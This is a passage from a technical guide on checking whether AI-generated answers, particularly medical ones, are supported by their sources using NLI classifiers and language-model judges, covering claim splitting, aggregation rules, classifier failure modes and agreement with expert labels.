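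They tested this on contracts averaging 80 sentences. F1, a combination of precision and recall, averaged 0.42 over the entailed and contradictory labels when the strongest single sentence determined the label. It rose to 0.53 when SENTLI reclassified the five strongest sentences of each kind together. In a separate test on documents of more than 512 tokens, mostly news, F1 was 0.21 when SENTLI was given the whole document and 0.41 when the strongest sentence determined the label. Reclassifying did not improve that result.

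Choosing sentences by entailment score also worked better than choosing them by similarity. In one example, the hypothesis was that a contract's confidential information includes only technical information. A similarity search returned a clause about using confidential information only for the project, which shares words with the hypothesis but doesn't show whether it is true. SENTLI gave its highest contradiction score to the clause that refutes the hypothesis by defining confidential information as information "of whatever form".

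Because the program selects each sentence by its score alone, it may miss a sentence that supports a claim only in combination with another, which is a problem for Mr Shah's antibiotic. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly support inferences that combine sentences, but they saw little sign of the problem because most sentences in their documents were self-contained. It may be more common in clinical notes, which contain fragments and abbreviations.

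### HaluMap: correcting for sentences that match everything

In the contract example, SENTLI gave its highest entailment score to a stray fragment, "You the subject-matter expert", which has nothing to do with confidential information. Some context sentences get high scores against almost any hypothesis, so a method that keeps the highest score is likely to pick them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, correct for this by also comparing the source with itself. Their method, HaluMap, builds the same kind of matrix as SummaC, with all three label probabilities in each cell. It then builds a second matrix from the source document alone, pairing each sentence with the others. A document should rarely contradict itself, so a source sentence that seems to contradict many of its neighbours is probably one that the classifier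 handles badly. HaluMap averages each source sentence's scores within the document and subtracts that average from its scores against the answer:

corrected score = score against the answer sentence − average score within the source

HaluMap takes a source sentence's contradiction score against an answer sentence and subtracts the source sentence's average contradiction score within its own document. If that average is 0.60, a score of 0.70 drops to 0.10. If the average is 0.02, a score of 0.65 only drops to 0.63. HaluMap adjusts entailment scores the same way.

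Chen and colleagues report that HaluMap reaches 75.8% balanced accuracy on five of the SummaC datasets, compared with 70.7% for SummaC without its trained layer. Without the correction, HaluMap still scores 74.4% by the printed average, although the five individual scores average 74.1%. Much of its remaining lead over SummaC probably comes from using DeBERTa, a different classifier from SummaC's. The correction adds only one to two points, nearly all of it on three of the five datasets. On HaluEval, a set of summaries, dialogues and question-answer pairs, it adds half a point.

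On a larger collection that includes answers to search queries, corrected HaluMap scored 69.6% and SummaC 67.9%. The small checking model from *MiniCheck* (2024), which was trained for this kind of task, scored 74.7%. HaluMap needs no training, but an evaluator who has a trained checker has little reason to use HaluMap instead.

The assumption about self-contradiction is also doubtful for patient records. A doctor may suspect a heart attack in Monday's note and rule it out in Wednesday's. HaluMap would treat part of that conflict as background noise. A fact repeated throughout the record also gets a high average entailment score, so the correction may weaken good evidence for it.

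### Whole answer, sentence or atomic claim

Evaluators also have to choose how much of the answer to label at a time. Labeling the whole answer at once takes little compute and keeps every sentence in context, but an unsupported sentence can go unnoticed among supported ones, as with the summary that scored 0.91. Individual sentences are easy to separate and show to a reader. But one sentence can contain several facts, and evaluators who want to check them separately split it into atomic claims, usually by prompting a language model.

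The choice of unit can change the score more than the quality of the answer does. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a summary of a news report about a man who had measles when he died. The inquest had yet to open and the cause of death was unknown, but the summary called it a death from measles and described the inquest as already open. Only one of the summary's five atomic claims is supported, a score of 20%. Cattan and colleagues also split the summary into 12 smaller units, each linking one verb or noun to one detail, such as who died or how. Seven of these are supported, a score of 58%.

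"The man died of measles", for example, counts as one unsupported claim, even though the man did die. In their annotated data, 27% of the verbs and event nouns had a similar mix of supported and unsupported details. The same text could therefore score 58% with one tool and 20% with another, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know what unit each tool counts.

Claims also have to make sense without the sentences around them. Rewriting them so that they do is called decontextualisation. These examples show what it has to preserve:

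| Answer | Careless split | Claim that stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes. It can upset the stomach." | "It can upset the stomach." | "Metformin can upset the stomach." |
| "If your kidneys are healthy, you can take ibuprofen for a few days." | "Your kidneys are healthy." "You can take ibuprofen." | "People with healthy kidneys can take ibuprofen for a few days." |
| "She stopped the tablets because they made her dizzy." | "She stopped the tablets." "The tablets made her dizzy." | "She stopped the tablets because they made her dizzy." |

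In the ibuprofen example, the careless split creates a claim about the reader's kidneys that the answer never made, and turns conditional advice into general advice. A source that tells kidney patients to avoid ibuprofen might contradict the general advice but not the original answer. In the last example, both pieces are correct, but the split removes the link between them. If she stopped the tablets because of the cost, the original sentence is false, but both pieces still pass.

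Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, sort such faults into lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. Different methods produce different faults. For a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, the prompt from FActScore produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what it is a factor in. VeriScore, a method that extracts only claims it considers verifiable, left out the sentence about those factors. Across their datasets, FActScore tended to split too far and VeriScore to lose context.

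A detail lost in splitting can be mistaken for an omission in the text under test. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had language models rewrite hospital notes and then split both versions into atomic facts. They measured recall as the share of facts from the original that were entailed by the list of facts from the new note, not by the note itself, so any detail dropped from that list could lower recall. Recall was 0.31 for long notes that a small Llama model rewrote in one go, and 0.79 when the model rewrote notes in pieces of about 150 words. The splitting method was the same each time, so most of the difference must come from what the model left out when rewriting. Precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87, apparently because the model misread some pieces without the rest of the note.

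*VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 segments and the claims its program split from them. The review found problems in 11 segments (9%), including five where the meaning had shifted slightly and two where a pronoun still had no referent. Correcting the claims by hand changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. That is negligible for comparing systems, but a slight shift in meaning could still matter in a single answer about a drug dose.

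### TriQua: conditions as separate parts

Keeping every condition inside a claim preserves its meaning but makes it less atomic. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by storing each fact as a core statement, with a subject, relation and object, and attaching any conditions as separate qualifiers. For example, the claim that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, has the core "France has a population of 64.5 million" and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion.

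The language model that does the checking sees the core and its qualifiers together, so it knows which year the figure is for. If something is unsupported, it marks the part at fault. Each core and each qualifier then counts as one unit:

TriQua score = supported units / all units

If the source gives that population for 2025, the claim scores 2/3. VeriScore would keep the claim whole and give it zero. Splitting it into ordinary triples would produce a population figure without a year, which a source may support even if its figure is for a different year.

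Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human annotations of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for a method based on triples and 0.090 for VeriScore. The ranking was the same or better for TriQua with four other models, but the differences are small. Scoring TriQua's facts as whole claims raised the error to 0.092, which suggests that most of its advantage over VeriScore comes from partial credit. The human annotators counted atomic facts, which favored scores that count small units.

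Partial credit suits biographies better than medical advice. For example, an answer might state that ibuprofen is safe in the last weeks of pregnancy, when the reference leaflet lists it as safe for most adults but unsafe in those weeks. If the statement is split into a core claim (ibuprofen is safe) and a qualifier (in the last weeks of pregnancy), the core might be labeled as supported and the qualifier as unsupported, so a dangerous sentence would score 1/2.

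TriQua also faces a tradeoff between small units and full context. Two language models judged the facts extracted from a harder set of long answers. One of them, Qwen, judged that the original text entailed 98.5% of TriQua's facts and 97.0% of VeriScore's, but that only 95.4% of TriQua's facts stood alone, compared with 98.0% of VeriScore's. VeriScore sometimes made facts stand alone by adding details that were not in the original text. An evaluator can run the same entailment check on any splitting method, with the answer as premise and each claim as hypothesis. The check catches altered meanings and dropped conditions, but not claims that the method left out.

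### When splitting the answer helps

Splitting a claim can help because strong support for one part can hide the lack of support for the rest. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes compound claims in which the evidence supports two parts and contradicts a third. A classifier that judged such a claim whole could label it supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same error in its own system, which accepted multi-part claims on partial evidence when it had not split them far enough.

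Better classifiers make this mistake less often, so the errors that splitting introduces can outweigh its benefit. Hu and colleagues tested three ways of splitting on WICE, a set of Wikipedia claims averaging 34 tokens. The table gives balanced accuracy with AlignScore and MiniCheck, the stronger of the two.

| Splitting method | Claims per input | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
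| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| WICE's own method | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

The best splitting method raised AlignScore's score by two points, which still left it close to guessing. Every method lowered MiniCheck's score, and FActScore lowered it by nine points. Part of the loss may come from retrieval, because Wikipedia articles were retrieved separately for each claim and could be the wrong ones. An evaluator who already has the context would avoid that problem.

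Rewriting the split claims can repair some of the damage done by splitting. On longer answers from ChatGPT, FActScore's splitting reduced GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. When a language model checked the claims for faults and rewrote them, accuracy rose to 67.0%, slightly higher than without splitting.

Splitting claims also showed no clear benefit in tests with fixed evidence. *MiniCheck* compared whole claims with atomic facts and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checkers. Since a claim usually had two to four facts, splitting multiplied the number of checks by the same factor, and the paper advises against it until it brings a clear benefit. In 2026, Liu and colleagues got a similar result with much stronger models on a collection of short, difficult claims. Qwen3.5-397B scored an F1 of 86.2% when it judged claims whole, 85.9% when they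 were split with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with plain triples. With a smaller Qwen model, the gap between whole claims and TriQua was four points. TriQua scored lower mainly because it rejected supported claims, since one failed part was enough to fail the whole claim. Liu and colleagues read 50 of these errors and found that the dataset's own label was wrong or unclear in many of them.

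Splitting a claim seems to help when each part has its own evidence. On a set of social media rumours, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that F1 rose by 0.06 when each part came with evidence matched to it, but hardly changed when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding the parts without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

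Splitting an answer into sentences is a sensible default when checking it against one short context. Evaluators can split further into atomic claims when a long sentence lists several facts or when somebody has to correct the exact error. A strong language model can judge each sentence with the whole answer in view, so it can tell what the pronouns refer to without any rewriting.

### From many labels to one verdict

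Once every sentence has a score, an aggregation rule combines the scores. The rules' results differ most when a single sentence is unsupported. In the table, every supported sentence has an entailment probability of 0.95, and the one unsupported sentence has 0.10.

| Rule | Four sentences, one unsupported | Ten sentences, one unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.51 |
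| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of sentences above 0.5 | 75% | 90% |
| Any contradiction | Fails only if the label is "contradictory" | The same |

The mean rises as the answer gets longer, just as the Med-NLI sentence score rises with padding. Laban and colleagues' three-sentence summary scores 0.67 with its unsupported sentence and 0.985 without it. A reader who saw only the 0.67 would notice the problem only if they knew how high a fully supported summary scores.

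Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, and accept an answer if the result is above 0.5. This rule rejects the four-sentence answer but narrowly accepts the ten-sentence one.

Taking the minimum sentence score keeps an unsupported sentence from being averaged away, but it also means that a single mistake by the classifier can decide the verdict. Small changes in formatting can cause such mistakes. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi found that AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct sentence about mountains 2,000 feet high, and 0.02 to the same sentence without the comma in the number. In SummaC's tests, replacing the mean with the minimum reduced balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. On the same six datasets, Schuster and colleagues got about 73.5% with the minimum and 73.3% with the mean, after SENTLI had reclassified the strongest evidence. The minimum is probably usable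 only with sentence scores of that quality.

Counting only contradictions, as in K-QA's hallucination rate, lets false additions pass along with true ones. It can also raise many false alarms on long texts. HaluMap's contradiction score is the highest value across all pairs of context and answer sentences, so an error on one pair can flag a sound answer. With 30 context sentences and ten answer sentences, there are 300 pairs, and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per pair would flag 26% of sound answers if the errors were independent.

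*CREDENCE* sets out a stricter rule. A claim is contradicted if any part is contradicted, neutral if no part is contradicted but at least one is neutral, and supported if every part is supported. Elsewhere the paper describes taking the majority label instead, which would accept a claim with two supported parts and one contradicted part, even though splitting is meant to catch such claims.

Any rule that requires every sentence to pass becomes harsher with length. Suppose the classifier passes a supported sentence 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. A fully supported ten-sentence answer then passes with probability

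0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the rule rejects about two thirds of perfect answers. If each sentence contained three atomic claims and each claim passed 90% of the time, only 4% of perfect answers would pass. For the rule to pass 90% of perfect ten-sentence answers, the classifier would have to pass about 99% of supported sentences.

Allowing one or two failures fixes this but also lets more answers with unsupported sentences pass. The next table adds an answer with one unsupported sentence and assumes that the classifier wrongly passes such a sentence 10% of the time.

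| Sentences that must pass | Fully supported answers accepted | Answers with one unsupported sentence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 4% |
| At least nine | 74% | 43% |
| At least eight | 93% | 79% |

None of these rules works well for finding a single error in a long answer. Moving the cut-off for each sentence, which the section on thresholds covers, trades missed errors for false alarms or the reverse, and only a more accurate classifier reduces both.

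Real errors are not independent. A classifier that misreads an abbreviation will probably misread it each time it appears, so its mistakes cluster in certain answers. If they clustered completely, 90% of supported answers would pass. The true figure for a given classifier lies between 35% and 90%, and evaluators can find it only by running the rule on answers that people have fully checked.

The choice of rule also depends on how the result will be used. The share of supported sentences is stable and easy to interpret when comparing two models over thousands of answers, if the answers are of similar length. A system that sends answers to patients without review needs something closer to the all-sentences rule, and has to accept many false rejections. If a clinician reviews the output, the system may only need to flag individual sentences, without judging the whole answer. With the 90% classifier,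 a perfect ten-sentence answer would have one wrongly flagged sentence on average, and checking that sentence takes the clinician less time than rewriting a rejected answer.

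## Where the labels go wrong and how to notice

Even when a classifier is right 90% of the time, its mistakes cluster in certain kinds of sentence, such as reports of what a doctor suspected or advice that applies only under a condition. An evaluator who knows these kinds can look for them in the results and test the classifier on them with a few dozen altered pairs before relying on a score.

### Shared words mistaken for support

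"Aspirin replaced warfarin" does not entail "Warfarin replaced aspirin", although the two sentences contain the same words. A classifier will get this pair wrong if it has learned to predict "entailed" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for this habit with HANS, a dataset of 30,000 pairs written from templates. Every hypothesis reuses words from its premise, but it follows from the premise in only half the pairs. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got 84% of MultiNLI's test pairs right but labelled nearly all the HANS pairs as entailed. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%.

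The training data explains much of this. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the label is entailment, but only 261 in which the words overlap fully and the label is not entailment. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn to treat negation as an exception and still label other high-overlap pairs as entailment. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. BERT can evidently learn to use word order, but few MultiNLI examples require it.

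That version of BERT dates from 2018, and its scores are a poor guide to how later classifiers perform. The habit is still worth testing for because generated answers often borrow their source's wording. A sign of it is that entailment scores rise with the share of words copied from the context, so near-copies with the roles reversed pass while correct paraphrases fail.

### Suspicions, reports and plans

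"The referring doctor suspected pneumonia" does not establish whether the patient had pneumonia, so the right label for "The patient had pneumonia" is neutral. "The surgeon removed the gallbladder" is also neutral given "The surgeon planned to remove the gallbladder", because the operation may not have taken place. Changing the verb can change the label, since "The doctor knew that the patient had pneumonia" would entail "The patient had pneumonia".

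Language models have had trouble with such verbs. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) placed premises that entailed their hypotheses after 23 expressions that do not commit the speaker to what follows, which changed the correct label to neutral. GPT-4 answered "entailed" less often, but still very frequently. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) observes that human readers also tend to judge the reported event true even after a verb like "believed", so some of the error may come from human labels in the training data.

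De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem while breaking sentences into short facts for *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her" contains the statement that Bob was looking for Jordan, which may be false. In early trials, various language models were only about 65% accurate at identifying whether a text asserted such a statement, so the researchers stopped treating these statements as separate facts.

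Evaluators who split answers into atomic claims face the same decision. If the splitting step turns "The doctor suspected pneumonia" into "The patient had pneumonia", the classifier never receives the word "suspected". The 65% figure comes from general language models, not NLI classifiers, and the paper does not name the models or describe the trial sentences.

In the main experiment, Mistral Large 2 showed the opposite fault. It rejected 22.5% of its own candidate inferences about everyday social situations, while the majority of human readers rejected 7.0%. On shorter, more factual sentences the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifteen sentences of each type are too few to establish whether models infer too much or too little, and the answer may depend on the text.

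In a medical evaluation, this error lets answers pass when they list possible diagnoses as established ones. To find these answers, the evaluator can search the supporting source sentences for words like "suspected", "reported", "planned" and "advised", then read the answer sentences that those sources were judged to entail.

### Hedges and conditions

Advice like "If your kidneys are healthy, you can take ibuprofen", from the previous section, changes its meaning without the condition. HANS includes sentences with the same structure, such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". BERT recognised in 49% of cases that the first half does not follow from the full sentence, but never recognised this for the second half, which contains the advice in the ibuprofen example.

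A related mistake is to treat "unlikely" as "impossible". Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, describe a woman with a mild fever and pain near one kidney but no cough. The hypothesis is that pneumonia is ruled out. One language model reasoned that pneumonia seemed unlikely and answered "entailed". The paper's label is "contradictory", and "neutral" might be defensible, but the hypothesis does not follow without an X-ray or further examination.

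A classifier can also give a correct answer a lower score because it is worded cautiously. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model. The checker uses bart-large-mnli, a general classifier trained on MultiNLI, with each retrieved document as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. Openings such as "Based on the provided context" lowered the entailment score even when the answer was correct.

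Qwen 3.5 35B wrote longer and more hedged answers than Llama 3.3 70B. On questions with clean documents, its average trust score, 40% of which comes from entailment, was about 0.64, compared with 0.83 for Llama. The checker wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of Qwen's 85 clean samples. Ranking the two models by this score would partly mean ranking their writing styles. An easy way to check for this effect is to remove stock openings and score the answers again, since the score should hardly change.

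### Numbers, units and negation

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, report a competition on clinical-trial reports that tested whether classifiers respond to small changes in meaning. The dataset, NLI4CT, has 2,400 expert-labelled statements about 1,000 breast cancer trials, with only two labels, entailed and contradictory. For the competition, the organisers altered the test statements. One original is that the trial's treatment "lasts a total of 14 days", and the altered versions include these:

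| Altered wording | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "lasts 2 weeks" | Entailed |
| "lasts a total of 3 hours" | Contradictory |
| "spans an entire year" | Contradictory |
| The original statement with a medical definition added in front | Entailed |

The last label depends on a convention. The organisers treat the definition as true and irrelevant to the trial, but a three-label classifier could reasonably output "neutral" because the report does not support the definition.

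The organisers define two measures:

- consistency = the share of edits that keep the meaning after which the system's label stays the same
- faithfulness = the share of edits that change the meaning after which the system's label changes, counting only originals that the system labelled correctly

"Faithfulness" here is unrelated to support from a context. The official scores also do not fit these definitions. Under the first definition, a system that gives every statement the same label should have a consistency of 1.00. But *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2024) reports 0.38 for always answering "entailed" and 0.62 for a model that always answered "contradictory". These figures add up to one, as accuracies would, so the scoring program seems to have counted correct labels, which is how the table describes the measures.

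| System | F1 on original statements | Correct when meaning changed | Correct when meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (average of 2 entries) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| DeBERTa (average of 5) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| T5 models (average of 3) | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| BART (1 entry) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Always "entailed" | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Always "contradictory" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

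On the original statements, the T5 entries did no better than a program that answers "entailed" every time. They also accepted almost two thirds of the statements that the organisers had changed to contradict the trial report. One of the three, a fine-tuned SciFive, caught only 28% of these altered statements. GPT-4 and DeBERTa scored almost the same on the original statements and differed clearly only on the altered ones.

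These are 2024 systems, and stronger models have since replaced them. The overall results also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from numbers, because the test set mixes 276 numerical contradictions with 1,500 made by rewriting the statement in other ways.

A more recent study, *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), tested only numbers, using questions about patients' vital signs. Most of the 17 language models tested found a single recorded value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on questions that required comparing or combining values. Extra training on medical text sometimes made a model much worse. The task was question answering, but an entailment check can need the same steps. To label "Her systolic pressure stayed below 140 all week", a classifier has to compare every reading with 140. Ordinary code can make these comparisons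 more reliably once a program has extracted the readings.

A classifier may ignore "not" because everything else matches, or treat it as a sign of contradiction. McCoy and colleagues mention the second error, which comes from training sets where "not" is common in contradictory hypotheses. Given the premise "No history of diabetes", such a classifier could label "The patient does not have diabetes" contradictory. MedNLI's link between normal findings and contradiction could have a similar effect. The evaluator can sort the answer sentences by label and count how many in each group contain "no", "not" or "normal". If nearly all the sentences with these words are labeled contradictory, the classifier is probably reacting to the words themselves.

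### Medical knowledge that the text leaves out

Some labels depend on a fact that appears in neither the premise nor the hypothesis. In the 2025 study by Jullien and colleagues, one premise describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes, severe kidney disease and an eGFR of 25 who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The hypothesis is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The study labels this hypothesis contradictory, although nothing in the premise warns against metformin. The label depends on knowing that doctors should not prescribe metformin when the eGFR is below 30, because it can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid.

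Six language models averaged 4% accuracy on ten pairs that combined a drug, a dose and a patient in this way. When asked directly whether a dose was unsafe, all but the smallest model were right at least 96% of the time. The models evidently had the relevant information but did not use it when choosing an entailment label. Across four kinds of task, accuracy averaged 25% on the labels and 92% on the direct questions.

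The 25% probably overstates the problem, because some of the labels are doubtful. In one pair, 8 of 20 wounds treated with a cream healed within 14 days, and the hypothesis is that the cream speeds up healing. There was no comparison group, so the result neither proves nor disproves the claim. The paper praises a model for answering "neutral", but the paper's template for such pairs gives "contradictory" as the correct label. The label for the metformin pair is doubtful too, because an unsafe dose could still lower the woman's blood sugar.

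The follow-up, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the instructions matter. Its method sorts each pair by the kind of reasoning needed, gives the model a procedure for that kind, and checks the result. Scores rose by up to 42 points and reached 98% on cause and effect. The cause-and-effect procedure also specifies that an unsupported causal claim counts as contradictory, so part of the gain may come from telling the models how the dataset's labels work. An evaluator's prompt should likewise specify how to label a claim that is merely unproven.

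Repeating the check would not have exposed these errors, because in the first study an average of 87% of repeated responses to a pair gave the same label, whether or not it was right. A clinician needs to read a sample of the sentences labeled neutral, since valid medical inferences tend to get that label, and of the sentences labeled entailed that concern a drug's use in a particular patient.

### Unrelated text labelled contradictory

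Giri and colleagues found that bart-large-mnli gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. For instance, it might label a passage about eczema as contradicting an answer about pneumonia. The likely cause is the assumption, mentioned in the first section, that the two texts share a subject.

This appears in a single sentence of the paper, which doesn't show the pairs or give their number, so it is more a warning than a measurement. Other classifiers may behave differently. RoBERTa-large-MNLI, trained on the same corpus, labelled most of Deka and Singh's passages neutral, although those passages were at least on the same topic as their evidence.

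The consequences for scoring can be severe. Suppose a search returns five passages, of which one supports the answer and four concern something else. With illustrative probabilities for a classifier of this kind, a correct answer and a wrong one would score as follows:

| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contradiction | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average contradiction | 0.79 | 0.99 |
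| Highest entailment | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A rule based on the highest contradiction score can't tell the two answers apart. A hallucination count like K-QA's would also be too high, because it would count omitted points as contradictions. On Med-NLI's scale, an off-topic answer would get −1 instead of the correct 0.

Giri and colleagues changed their scoring to use entailment only. Their factuality score combines the entailment probabilities of the documents that show meaningful support. If no document does, the answer gets 0.5, meaning inconclusive. They use a separate part of the checker to detect false material by looking for signs of tampering in the documents.

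This protects correct answers from irrelevant passages, but an answer that the documents contradict can get 0.5, the same score as one they do not mention. The fallback score was common when the documents were bare claims of 8 to 12 words. About 70% of the factuality scores were then 0.5, so the researchers had to lengthen the documents.

An evaluator who needs to count contradictions can first pair each answer with passages from other questions and see what share of these pairs the model labels as contradictions. If the share is 2%, the count for the original pairs is probably usable, but if it is 90%, that count mostly measures whether the texts are on the same subject. If the share is in between, the evaluator can count a contradiction only after checking that the passage and the claim concern the same patient, drug and time.

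### When people disagree about the label

Some apparent errors occur on pairs that careful readers label differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed in 2019 that disagreement over NLI pairs often persists when researchers collect more ratings or give raters more context, so carelessness is not the only cause. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset by Nie, Zhou and Bansal, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. Models of the time were almost perfect on pairs where people agreed but did barely better than guessing on pairs where people disagreed.

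If 60 of 100 readers choose "entailed" and 40 choose "neutral", a classifier that outputs "entailed" matches the majority but not the other 40. If the evaluator scores it against a single reader's label, the result depends mostly on which reader was chosen.

People disagree more on some questions than on others. In De Santis and colleagues' study, agreement with the majority was 80% to 83% when people judged whether a statement was factual, deducible or wrong. When they judged the order of events, it was 69% for the social situations and 77% for the shorter sentences. Discharge summaries raise both kinds of question, including questions about order such as whether a rash appeared before or after a new drug.

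A written rule can settle some of these cases, such as whether "suspected pneumonia" supports "pneumonia". For the rest, the evaluator can have several people label a sample and keep all their labels. The evaluator can then distinguish a classifier's "neutral" on a pair that split the labelers evenly from a clear error, such as accepting an answer that gives ten times the dose.

### Tests to run before using a score

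An evaluator can find most of these faults by changing one thing and checking the label again. The examples below use the source "Mr Shah took amoxicillin for seven days and went home on 12 March" and the answer "Mr Shah took amoxicillin for seven days".

| Test | Expected label | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use the answer as both texts | Entailed, with a probability near 1 | The program reads the labels in the wrong order |
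| Blank the premise | Neutral | The classifier guesses from the answer alone |
| Swap in another question's premise | Neutral | "Contradictory": it treats unrelated text as conflict. "Entailed": it accepts almost anything |
| Reverse the two texts | Neutral, because the answer omits the date | It relies on shared words or a shared topic |
| Negate the sentence ("did not take") | Contradictory | It overlooks negation, or the answer is missing from the input |
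| Change the number ("for ten days") | Contradictory | It overlooks numbers |
| Reword the number ("for a week") | Entailed | It reacts to any change in wording |
| Submit an off-topic answer | Neutral | The score rewards or punishes irrelevance |
| Submit an empty answer | None: the program should record a missing answer | Missing answers count as passes |

The rewording test is as important as the tests that introduce errors, because a classifier that always answers "contradictory" passes both the negation test and the number test. Aguiar and colleagues' ClinicalBERT model always gave that answer in the clinical-trial competition. In the number test, raising the number is safer than lowering it, because a lower number can still be true. Someone who took a drug for seven days did, strictly speaking, take it for five.

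A blank premise is unlike anything in the training data, so one odd label means little. Blanking the premises of 50 answers and comparing the new labels with the originals is more informative. If most labels stay the same, the source is hardly affecting them. When testing with off-topic answers, the evaluator should include the kinds of broken output the system produces. Including a few lists of percentages might have exposed the problem behind Robin-medical's odd scores.

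Each test needs a few dozen pairs from the evaluator's own material. Even if 30 pairs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The evaluator should also check the label of the altered sentence, because an average over many sentences can hide the change.

Two programming mistakes can make a classifier look bad. The first is reading the labels in the wrong order. Some classifiers list contradiction first and others list entailment first, so code written for one can read the wrong number from another. If entailment and contradiction are swapped, the best answers get the worst scores. The second is assuming a fixed order when the software sorts the labels by probability. A program that always reads the first number then gets the highest of the three, whatever its label. This mistake is recognizable because no score is ever below one third.

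The second mistake is to send the premise and the hypothesis as separate inputs. Much classification software treats each item in a list of texts as a complete input, so a list of two texts produces two results, neither of which compares them. If the program keeps the first result, every answer checked against the same source gets the same score. If it keeps the second, the score depends only on the answer, which the evaluator can see immediately by swapping in another question's premise.

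## Agreement with human judgement and the choice of threshold

Altered pairs can expose particular faults, but they don't show how often a check is wrong on real answers. To measure that, evaluators compare the check's labels with those of people who have read the same texts. They also need these human labels to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a sentence counts as supported.

### What each measure leaves out

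GPT-4o's agreement with clinical experts on *FactEHR*, the dataset of clinical notes, depends heavily on the measure used. Four language models broke 2,168 notes into short facts. GPT-4o then judged, for 987,266 pairs, whether a note supported a fact or whether a list of facts supported a sentence from the note. Clinical experts labelled 1,036 of these pairs. GPT-4o accepted 96.1% of the pairs the experts labelled as entailed and rejected 64.7% of the others. The last three results in the table are derived from the published rates.

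| Measure | GPT-4o's result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.7% | Accepting every pair would already score about 70% |
| Precision and recall on entailed pairs | 0.86 and 0.96 | How many unsupported pairs it rejects |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.4% | Which of the two errors is more common |
| Cohen's kappa | About 0.66 | Which of the two errors is more common |
| Pass-rate drift | About +8 points | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |

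Pass-rate drift is the share of texts the judge accepts minus the share people accept. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports it for eight language models, along with false positive and false negative rates, because a judge can be fairly accurate but consistently lenient or strict.

*FactEHR* reports the precision and recall in its main text and concludes that GPT-4o is a reasonable proxy for human judgement, but it gives the 64.7% only in an appendix. That figure means GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the pairs the experts had rejected, although the researchers had expected it to reject 87% of them. Some of these pairs were probably borderline, since the experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.67, about the same as GPT-4o's agreement with them. But GPT-4o's errors lean towards acceptance, which is a problem when the aim is to find unsupported facts.

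The same benchmark shows why a good score on short pairs may not carry over to long records. Llama-3-8B recognised 97.3% of the entailed pairs in MultiNLI but only 44.7% of those from clinical notes. For 36% of the clinical pairs, its reply didn't follow the required format, and the researchers counted these replies as rejections. An evaluator who saw only the final score could wrongly conclude that the model was applying a strict standard, when it had often just failed to format its reply correctly.

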